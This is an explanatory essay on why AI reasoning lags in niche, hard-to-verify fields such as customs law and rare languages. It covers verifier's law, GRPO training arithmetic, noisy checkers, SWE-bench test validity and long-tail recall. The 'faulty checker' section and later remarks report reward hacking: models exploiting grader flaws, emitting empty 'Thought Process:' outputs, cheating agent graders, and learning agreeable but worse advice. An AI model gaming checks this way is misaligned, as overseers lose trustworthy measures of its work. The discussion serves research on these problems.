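# Short-term and long-term limits of AI reasoning in niche, hard-to-verify fields

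## What is being claimed about the short and the long term?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and can answer questions, write software and work through problems step by step. Their abilities are uneven, which is usually called jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe models that perform at expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Much of this unevenness follows a pattern, with models doing best in fields like programming and mathematics, where written material is plentiful and a computer can test the answer. They do worse in niche fields, which have few practitioners and little public written material, and on hard-to-verify work, where judging quality is slow, costly, noisy or disputed.

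Many forecasters expect that, in the long term, general reasoning ability will make AI better than people in nearly every intellectual field, including the small and awkward ones. In the short term, they expect AI to keep lagging for some years wherever data are scarce and answers are hard to check. These beliefs are compatible because they concern different periods. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner argued that AI may keep getting better while still failing in important ways, and said that this fits with AI beating people at most or all things in the long run. She objected to forecasters who find the end point of a trend and skip to it. The order and timing of new abilities affect who gains and who loses power along the way.

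In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was 90% confident of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of his remaining doubt to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to tasks that nobody can readily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He expected AI to reach that level in programming in one or two years. Amodei's company profits from optimism about AI, so his concession about hard-to-verify work probably deserves more weight than his 90%.

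Patel asked Amodei why checking should matter so much if models really generalised, since people get good at things whether or not anyone can score them. Amodei answered that skills already spread substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and that the bad outcome he could imagine was one where the spreading stops partway. Much of the disagreement about the long term is about how far skills will spread this way. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes two possibilities, that general intelligence emerges from language models or that developers only ever tune them field by field.

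### How developers train and test models

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, calls this a form of imitation, because it pushes the model towards the patterns in what people have written. The breadth of the text matters a great deal. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained on a narrow body of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, and that generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide scrape of the internet. Even with broad data, a model gets little practice on subjects that people seldom write about.

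Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a problem, and training makes it more likely to repeat attempts that succeed and less likely to repeat those that fail. A test suite, an answer key, a proof-checking program, another model or a person checks whether each attempt succeeded. When the check is automatic, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

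Reasoning models are language models that have gone through this second stage and learned to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI introduced the first widely known family, o1, in September 2024. According to Toner, these models learned habits that ought to be useful anywhere, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or splitting a problem into parts.

An agent is a model with tools that let it run code, browse websites or send messages. It works through many steps without a person directing each one. The standard measure for agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's best model of March 2024 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks,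 and that its model of two years later had one of about 12 hours. It gives a recent doubling time of roughly four months.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the repair. Models' scores on it rose from low single digits to close to 100% in two years. Scores like these are most informative about work that is easy to score. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years are quick to check, and that other kinds would struggle to become popular. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) likens this focus on easily scored tasks to searching under the streetlight.

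In mid-2025, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* quoted Jack Morris's joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston.

### Scarce data and hard checking are separate obstacles

People often run "niche" and "hard to verify" together. A field can have either property without the other.

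| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Much public material** | Mainstream programming: vast amounts of public code, and tests that run in seconds | Business strategy: shelves of books and case studies, and results that take years to appear |
| **Little public material** | A rare programming language: few examples to learn from, but a compiler and tests still work | The customs law of a small country: few public rulings, and appeals that take years |

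Rare programming languages offer little data for training AI models. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how a lab that wants good results in one specific language, or in a niche of healthcare or finance, may have to laboriously find or generate the data. For a programming language, at least, the lab can use a compiler to discard generated examples that do not run. Plenty has been written about business strategy, but as Toner points out, nobody has a good way to tell which plan will work years later, and a company that does well may simply have been lucky.

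Customs law in a small country has both problems. Suppose an importer brings in a wristband that tells the time, counts heartbeats and displays phone messages. The duty depends on whether the tariff classifies it as a watch or as communications equipment. A model can use the international tariff headings and the many rulings that the United States and the European Union publish. It may have only a handful of rulings from the country in question, none about wristbands.

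Suppose the model picks communications equipment and the customs officer agrees. Two years later, a tribunal sides with the importer, who says the product is a watch, and the customs authority appeals. Nobody knows whether the model was right until the last court rules. A developer who wanted to train on such disputes could use the officers' first decisions, which come quickly but are sometimes wrong, or wait for final judgments and get only a few reliable grades a year.

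The errors that researchers report in law fit this example. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models can do well on bar exam questions and still frequently invent answers about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases. The models can apply general legal reasoning to these questions but lack the local facts. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), which tries to extend RLVR to agriculture, law and medicine, starts from the same two obstacles: expert annotation is expensive, which keeps good data scarce, and automatic checkers handle open-ended text badly.

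The wristband dispute eventually has a right answer, because the last court supplies one. A question can therefore have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner made this point in disputing a common claim that the first reasoning models suit questions with clearly right or wrong answers. Her example is a chemist who asks whether a certain reaction route will produce a certain substance. The question has a yes-or-no answer, but finding it takes real experiments. Conversely, a poem that has to meet a set of constraints has no single correct version, but anyone can quickly see whether a given poem meets them. Wei, who lists five properties that make a task checkable, gives the example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

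"Hard to verify" therefore covers many different kinds of task. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader commenting on that essay predicts that AI will automate tasks that are only expensive to verify much sooner than the rest. That seems plausible, because money and laboratory time will answer the chemist's question but won't make a ten-year business plan play out any faster.

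The table also omits some factors. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds the consequences of errors, which in his view explain why AI research assistants proved more useful than agents that shop with real money. Toner adds the need for context that nobody has written down. A colleague of hers manages research finances at Georgetown University, which involves dealing with clumsy web portals and out-of-date guidance, and knowing whom to call for an exception. She says the job is not the peak of human intellect, but very little of it would fit into a prompt, and a model built to do it would probably be useless at another university.

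### Late, slow or stuck

AI's lag in customs law could mean that it will follow the same path later, that it is improving more slowly, or that it will stop improving before it reaches the level of a good customs lawyer. Only the last possibility contradicts the long-term claim that AI will eventually surpass people in every field. With a fixed delay or slower but continuing progress, AI still surpasses them eventually, even if it always remains better in some fields than in others.

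A single measurement cannot distinguish a fixed lag from slower growth or a ceiling. Suppose the time horizon in programming starts at one hour and doubles every four months, so that it reaches 64 hours after two years, and the horizon in another field is then 8 hours. That field might be following programming twelve months behind. It might also have started at one hour and doubled every eight months, or it might have just hit a ceiling. Two years later, programming would be at 4,096 hours. The other field would be at 512 hours if its lag were fixed, 64 if its growth were slower and 8 if it had hit a ceiling. With slower growth, its lag would have increased from twelve months to twenty-four. A forecaster therefore needs a series of measurements over years, in units that mean the same thing in both fields.

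Almost nobody has tracked AI's performance on hard-to-check work over time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Rob Wiblin reviewed the available tests of messy, real-world tasks and found that AI does much worse on these tasks than on clean ones. He thinks progress on them is probably slower too. But he knows of no evaluation that can show whether the gap is widening or shrinking, and he doubts that a 20% gain on one kind of task can be compared with a 10% gain on the other.

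Anthropic favours the view that AI's weak areas are behind and will catch up. It reports that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, including what it calls "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding work rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But these are all programming tasks, programming has the best feedback of any field, and another copy of Claude judged the successes. The figures are therefore weak evidence about business strategy and even weaker evidence about customs law.

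In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) ("SWE" is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI judgement, meaning the ability to make good calls in cases that aren't straightforward, is poor in many domains and is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability of agents. He suggests this is because judgement doesn't currently transfer well between fields, so where developers have done little reinforcement learning, it improves mainly through pretraining. He estimates that pretraining progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. His view is based on his own attempts to automate research projects with AI, which are closer to hard-to-verify work than Anthropic's coding figures but are only one person's experience.

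Fewer people firmly defend the possibility of a ceiling, though Anthropic allows that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would depend on a new idea. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar-sounding argument, but for a long delay rather than a ceiling. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says that some expertise takes calendar time because it comes from living through business cycles and once-a-decade events, which no number of copies of a model can experience before they happen. He puts the lag between superintelligence and senior-level competence at six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Courts would likewise keep issuing new customs rulings at their own pace, however clever the model.

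Scores that stay flat for years are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (August 2026) gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing a published AI safety study. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so pass-or-fail scoring made the ability seem to appear all at once, but scores against a list of 14 requirements had been rising since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so far off that a checker would have had almost nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023. This is only one task, and somebody could write a list of requirements for it. Still, anyone who judges a model's research ideas by whether they are good enough to use is scoring pass or fail, and could miss years of progress.

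In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improves suddenly on small sets of tasks or steadily across many, using more than 3,000 labour-market tasks. Sudden gains would be consistent with developers succeeding in one field at a time and reaching small fields later, whereas steady gains would mean that AI improves in small fields along with the rest.

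The most direct test would be to give a lagging field good data and a reliable checker, then see whether AI performance improves. If it improves sharply, the lack of those inputs was holding the field back. If it doesn't improve, even when the test is repeated with a much stronger model, the case for a long-term limit becomes serious.

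## Why does AI improve fastest where answers are easy to check?

With a reliable checker, a developer can turn a task into something a model practises. In 2025 Wei called the resulting pattern "verifier's law". It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The five properties that make a task verifiable are:

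- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes seconds.
- **Scale:** the checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Graded reward:** the checker can rank several solutions to one problem, as well as pass or fail them.

The speed of a check is separate from its scale, which is how many checks can run at once. A retail chain could try a thousand business plans in a thousand towns at once, but it would still wait years for the first results. A model can go through 8,640 rounds of trying and correcting in a day if each check takes ten seconds, but only five rounds in a decade if each takes two years. The dispute over the customs duty on a wristband has an objective answer once the last court rules, but it meets almost none of the other conditions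 on the list.

Wei's law rests partly on the observation that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This is limited evidence, because nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties, which leaves few without them for comparison. Wei gives no scale for measuring verifiability, so "proportional" can't be taken literally. Wei also argues that neural networks learn most when training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information, and that all five properties help with one or the other. The claim that AI will solve everything checkable is a forecast, which Wei expected to come true within a few years for solvable problems with all five properties.

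In *Verifiability*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that AI can practise a task if it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. For any other task, developers have to hope that skills carry over from elsewhere, or use weaker methods such as training AI to imitate people.

People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem that would otherwise take a long time. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, a computer can check any number of programs. So how soon AI improves in a field depends partly on whether anyone has found it worthwhile to create answer keys or tests for it.

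### One step of training

Suppose a developer is training a model on a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Each attempt takes computing time, so the number is limited, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives eight as typical. A checker compares each final answer with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

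Training then compares each attempt with the others in its group. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek made popular with its R1 model. It calculates a number called the advantage for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (sd(r) + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) and sd(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update then makes the model more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. Larger advantages produce larger adjustments.

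If one attempt in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If four are right, each right attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

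If the model has a probability p of solving the problem, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups with at least one success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 10 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing from more than 99% of groups of attempts, though the developer still pays to generate and check every attempt. Larger groups help, but *sGPO* (2026) calculates that a group needs about 1/p attempts to expect one success, where p is the success rate, which becomes impractical on hard problems. Training is most efficient at intermediate success rates. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that at least 83% of groups are informative when the success rate is between 20% and 80%.

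A lot of training effort is wasted even in mathematics. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on about 17,000 problems with integer answers. When they drew problems at random, only 46% of the smaller model's groups of attempts and 53% of the larger one's were informative, meaning they contained both right and wrong attempts. They then used a short trial run to find problems the model was about to start solving, and drew those more often. The informative share rose to 61% for the smaller model, and its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5%.

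The arithmetic implies that training needs both a good checker and a model that already succeeds occasionally. Models could therefore look stuck for years in a field where they succeed once in a thousand attempts, then improve quickly after better pretraining raises that rate to a few per cent.

Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to give a model its first successes in Q, a programming language for financial databases that seldom appears in public code. Even after extra pretraining on Q, the model solved none of the test problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. When the researchers added two worked examples to some of the training problems and gradually phased them out, the model solved 26.3%, with no examples provided in the final test.

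Agashe and colleagues also used a graded reward. A program that passed two of its five tests earned partial credit, so the model could learn from a group of programs even when none passed every test. This is why Wei's fifth property matters most in fields where complete successes are rare. Partial credit is easy to give when the checker consists of separate tests, but much harder for a legal argument.

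### What a faulty checker does

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right and 495 wrong, so only about 17% of the accepted attempts are right. If the model were right half the time, about 95% of the attempts accepted by the same checker would be right. The checker therefore has to be more accurate in fields where the model is weaker.

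Training can often still work with this much noise. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes the process mathematically and finds that the model improves if the checker accepts right attempts more often than wrong ones, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If the checker accepts both equally often, the model drifts, and if it accepts wrong attempts more often, the model gets worse. In the example, a wrong approach fails 95 times out of 100, so over many groups training still pushes the model away from it.

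This reasoning assumes that the checker's errors are random. If the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, those answers earn full reward, and the model learns to give them as readily as right ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well with the checker without doing the task well.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and concludes that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, the researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", and the model's real success rate fell from 86% to under 1%. Similarly, when an AI judge tended to reward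 phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, 94% of the outputs by the end of training contained only the words "Thought Process:".

The 58 studies cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, perhaps because it had seen many of the problems before. Some of the models' apparent tolerance for noisy rewards could come from skills or answers they already had.

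Checkers tend to get worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which simple rule-based checkers recognised 86–93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science, where there are more ways to phrase the same answer. When developers replace the rules with an AI judge, it tends to accept wrong answers instead. Answers from stronger models can also be harder to check. In one study, a checker went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the model writing them improved.

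### Code that passes its tests

Software has the best automatic checkers of any large field of work, but they still miss much of what programmers care about. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 code changes written by AI. About nine in ten had passed the automatic tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and METR included the rest to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and METR asked them to judge it as they would in their normal work.

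The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the program or did not fix the original problem. On average, the models' pass rates were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the automatic tests did.

METR corrected for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgement. It mixed in changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those. The 24-point gap already accounts for this. Even experts reviewing code in their own projects judge inconsistently, so a developer who replaced the tests with maintainers would get grades that covered more of the job but were slower, more expensive and less consistent.

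The result has several limitations. Each model had one try, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after comments. METR thinks better instructions might resolve many of the complaints and does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. METR also estimated that the maintainers' pass rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That difference would matter a great deal in the long term if it persisted, but it shrank to about 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

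Tests can be too strict as well as too lax. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests reject many valid solutions by requiring a function name that the task never specified. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken because their tests demand unstated details, their tests accept incomplete work, or their instructions are misleading. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so part of the rise may not reflect better programming.

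### Checking during the work

Easy checking also helps after training, when a model is working. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes giving AI agents software projects that would take people months or years. The agent first writes a set of tests, then spends a very long time revising its program and rerunning them. It sometimes gets confused or makes a bad decision, but a failed test usually reveals the mistake so the agent can fix it. Greenblatt estimates that his agents did three to twelve months' worth of useful work in two such projects, though the code quality was low.

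Suppose an agent gets each step of a 500-step job right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The agent succeeds 0.7% of the time if it can't correct its mistakes, and 78% of the time if tests let it catch and fix 95% of them, even though it is no more skilful at any single step. This is why Greenblatt expects the length of task that AI can handle to grow faster and faster once a model can reliably notice its own errors, since it can then keep going more or less indefinitely.

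Programmers who work with agents give similar advice. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Verification* that an agent that can't check its output is "essentially guessing". He recommends tests that imitate real users, and using random inputs to compare a new system with the one it replaces. He warns that the tests must be quick and consistent, because an agent may learn to rerun an unreliable test until it passes.

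Recorded answers can be enough to train a model, but they can't be used to check its answers to new questions. A chemical company with records of 50,000 past reactions, for example, could train a model by asking it to predict each result and scoring the predictions against the records. When a chemist later asks about a new reaction, there is no record to check the model's prediction against, and the model cannot run the experiment.

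Greenblatt sorts tasks into three levels by how easy the work is to check. At the first level, the AI can easily check its own work, as it can with most well-specified software. At the second, where the reaction predictions would belong, a developer can easily check the work for training, but the AI can't easily check it on the job. At the third, checking is hard for both. He thinks AI performance drops much more between the first and second levels than between the second and third.

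If Greenblatt is right, much of AI's lead in programming comes from models testing and repairing their work at run time, in addition to what they learned through reinforcement learning. An AI assistant for customs lawyers that was trained on a large, well-labeled set of old rulings might then improve only modestly, because it would still have no way of finding out that today's advice was wrong. An experiment that gives a lagging field a checker should therefore provide it both during training and at run time. Otherwise, a disappointing result might be weak evidence about the field's long-term prospects. The ranking is Greenblatt's impression from his own projects, though, and he offers it tentatively. A controlled comparison would take a set of easily checked tasks and stop the models from running tests.

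Even complete access to a checker doesn't guarantee much progress. Greenblatt gave agents in the same kind of set-up an AI research task that was easy to check, but where people had already heavily optimised the thing to be improved. He estimates that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They could tell which changes helped, but they had few good ideas about what to change and spent most of their time on small adjustments. This counts against the simplest reading of verifier's law, in which checkability alone determines how fast AI improves.

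### Kinds of hard checking

In December 2026, Todd argued in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that checkability is a matter of degree. He thinks the standard training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and that people who see AI doing worse at these tasks wrongly conclude that it isn't improving quickly. How well this argument works depends on why a task is hard to check. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but hard to confirm, and the second group includes several quite different problems.

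Cost is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. If a laboratory test costs $50 and a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each success costs $50,000 in tests. At a success rate of 10%, each success costs $500. Better models therefore lower the cost of each success even if the price of a test never falls. AI can also do some of the checking. OpenAI says it can now use models to inspect benchmark tasks in more depth than was practical until recently, although it still had five engineers review each task that the first screening flagged.

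A shortage of experts is harder to fix, because money doesn't quickly produce more specialists in the customs law of a small country, so much depends on how a developer uses the few there are. An expert who grades a model's attempts one at a time might manage twenty a day, while one who writes an answer key or a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) can help to grade millions. The expert must also be able to tell which answers are correct. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, observes that checking is easy when human judgement is itself the standard and hard when the answer depends on facts outside it. A model can learn from a few editors what they consider clear writing. Customs lawyers can teach it which arguments they find convincing, but a court may decide differently.

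Delayed outcomes are a more persistent limit on training, but developers can partly avoid the wait by using old cases. For example, they can hide the outcome of a dispute from 2015, ask the model to predict it and score the answer immediately. This works in fields with long records and stable rules, provided that the outcome wasn't in the model's pretraining data. Business strategy is a poor fit because its records rarely show what would have happened under a different plan. Among fields where outcomes take a long time to emerge, I expect AI to improve much sooner in those with good archives.

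Some tasks have checks that are quick but open to manipulation. A client can rate a piece of financial advice within a minute, and a model trained on such ratings may learn to sound confident and agreeable. Todd's argument is weakest here because more training can raise the score while the advice gets worse. Developers can fix the flaws they discover. In one case that Gupta and Joshi review, tightening the graders for AI agents cut the share of successful cheats from 6.5% to 0.8%. In another, researchers trained AI judges to resist known tricks, but a new search still found phrases that fooled them 9% to 31% of the time. Progress in these fields is likely to be uneven and easy to overestimate.

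AI should generally improve slowest at work whose quality experts dispute. When competent people disagree about whether a novel is good or a philosophical argument succeeds, hiring more of them doesn't settle the question. A developer can still train a model to satisfy a particular panel. There are usually some points on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether an argument contradicts itself, and training can make progress on those. On the disputed points, a model could match the panel's taste perfectly and other experts would still dispute that it had improved.

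## Why do small fields with little data fall behind?

Small fields fall behind partly because their facts appear rarely in pretraining text, so models recall them poorly. Practitioners also know much that they have never written down. Few experts can write or grade training tasks, and AI developers invest first where the market is large. Better search can help with published facts, but not with unwritten knowledge.

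### Recalling rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall depends on how often a fact appears in its training text. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

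People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, leaving out the relevant documents for some questions the second time. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the number of documents probably affects recall. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to match people on rare questions, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has.

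That estimate now looks far too pessimistic, although the newer tests use different questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from recalling it. A model had stored a fact if it could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. To count as recalling the fact, it had to answer four questions, covering two wordings and both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results by how often people view the Wikipedia page were:

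| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 |
| Stored facts recalled with step-by-step reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

None of these questions needs a chain of deductions, so reasoning seems to help the model find facts it has stored. The reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall immediately, but far fewer of the facts they hadn't stored. Better reasoning therefore partly offsets the disadvantage of rare facts. But even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages are prominent compared with a small country's customs rulings, and a model can't recall a ruling that was never in its training data.

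Collecting more web text may not add many of these missing facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five datasets from different sources and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in all of them. Looking facts up worked much better. When they put the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, small models became most accurate on questions about the rarest facts, as people had been. An ordinary keyword search also helped most with rare facts, though it was slightly worse at finding them than at finding common ones.

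### Rare programming languages

Most expert work takes more than looking up a fact. Researchers can study how scarce data affects such work by setting the same programming problem in a common language and a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which hobbyists invent as puzzles or jokes. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub listed about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays.

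The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even though each prompt included the language's full documentation. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

These languages are also awkward by design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scarce data. Brainfuck has eight commands and no named variables, so even adding two numbers and printing the result takes careful bookkeeping. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, avoided this problem by using Gleam and MoonBit, two ordinary but very new languages. They tested four older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, on 227 hard tasks. The models solved 59–89% of the tasks in Python and Java, 27–84% in five less common languages such as Racket and Lua, and about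 1% or less in Gleam and MoonBit. Most of the failed programs in Gleam and MoonBit had syntax errors.

The models did better in Lua than in R in most of these tests, although Lua has about half as many public projects. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this is because Lua resembles Python. A small field that closely resembles a large one may therefore lag less than other fields with as little data.

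A strong reasoner might not need much training data from a small field if it can read the field's few sources when a question comes up. Giagnorio and colleagues tried this by retrieving passages from the documentation or similar code examples, but both helped only somewhat. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) instead describes an agent that browses the documentation's table of contents, opens the relevant sections and runs code to test its understanding. Its search tool matches meanings as well as exact words, because a model that doesn't know a programming language may not know its terms.

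Much stronger agents have since closed most of the gap on the esoteric languages. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, reused four of the five languages. This time the models could save files, run as many tests as they liked and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4, set to its highest reasoning effort, took part in both experiments:

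| Set-up for GPT-5.4 | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Documentation, and up to five rounds of correction after running the program | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Agent with files and unlimited test runs | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best agents mostly avoided writing directly in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which have little training data. They wrote programs in Python, which has much more, to produce the Brainfuck code, then tested and repaired those programs. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27.

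Weaker models benefited much less from the tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% across the four languages, although it scored within three points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score in a mainstream field can therefore be a poor guide to its performance in an unfamiliar one.

Sharma and colleagues also gave the winning strategy to weaker agents. Written advice made little difference, but when they added working helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. The still smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Good tools built by one expert in a niche field might therefore help some models more than a manual would.

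These results are strong evidence that scarce training data need not hold AI back for long when the rules are public and a computer can check the work. GPT-5.4 did badly with the documentation alone and nearly perfectly once it could experiment freely. An AI assistant for customs lawyers can't test its advice this way. But legal opinions use ordinary prose, which models already write well, so reading the sources may help more in law than it did in Brainfuck.

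### Rare human languages

Human languages are closer to law, because no program can check for certain whether a translation is good. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had 53 models translate the same English sentences into 29 other languages and back. Three AI judges then compared the resulting English with the original. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. English makes up about 41% of that collection, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001% each.

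Scarce text is probably only one cause, since some languages also differ more from English or have had less attention from developers. The performance gap for rare languages has been shrinking as companies release new models.

Burkert and colleagues also tested whether models could spot grammatical errors in sentences that linguists chose for their difficulty. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models, including those that translated competently, usually erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. This bears on whether a strong reasoner can make up for scarce data while it works. An agent can find mistakes in Brainfuck code by running the program, but a model writing in a rare language has to detect its mistakes without such a test.

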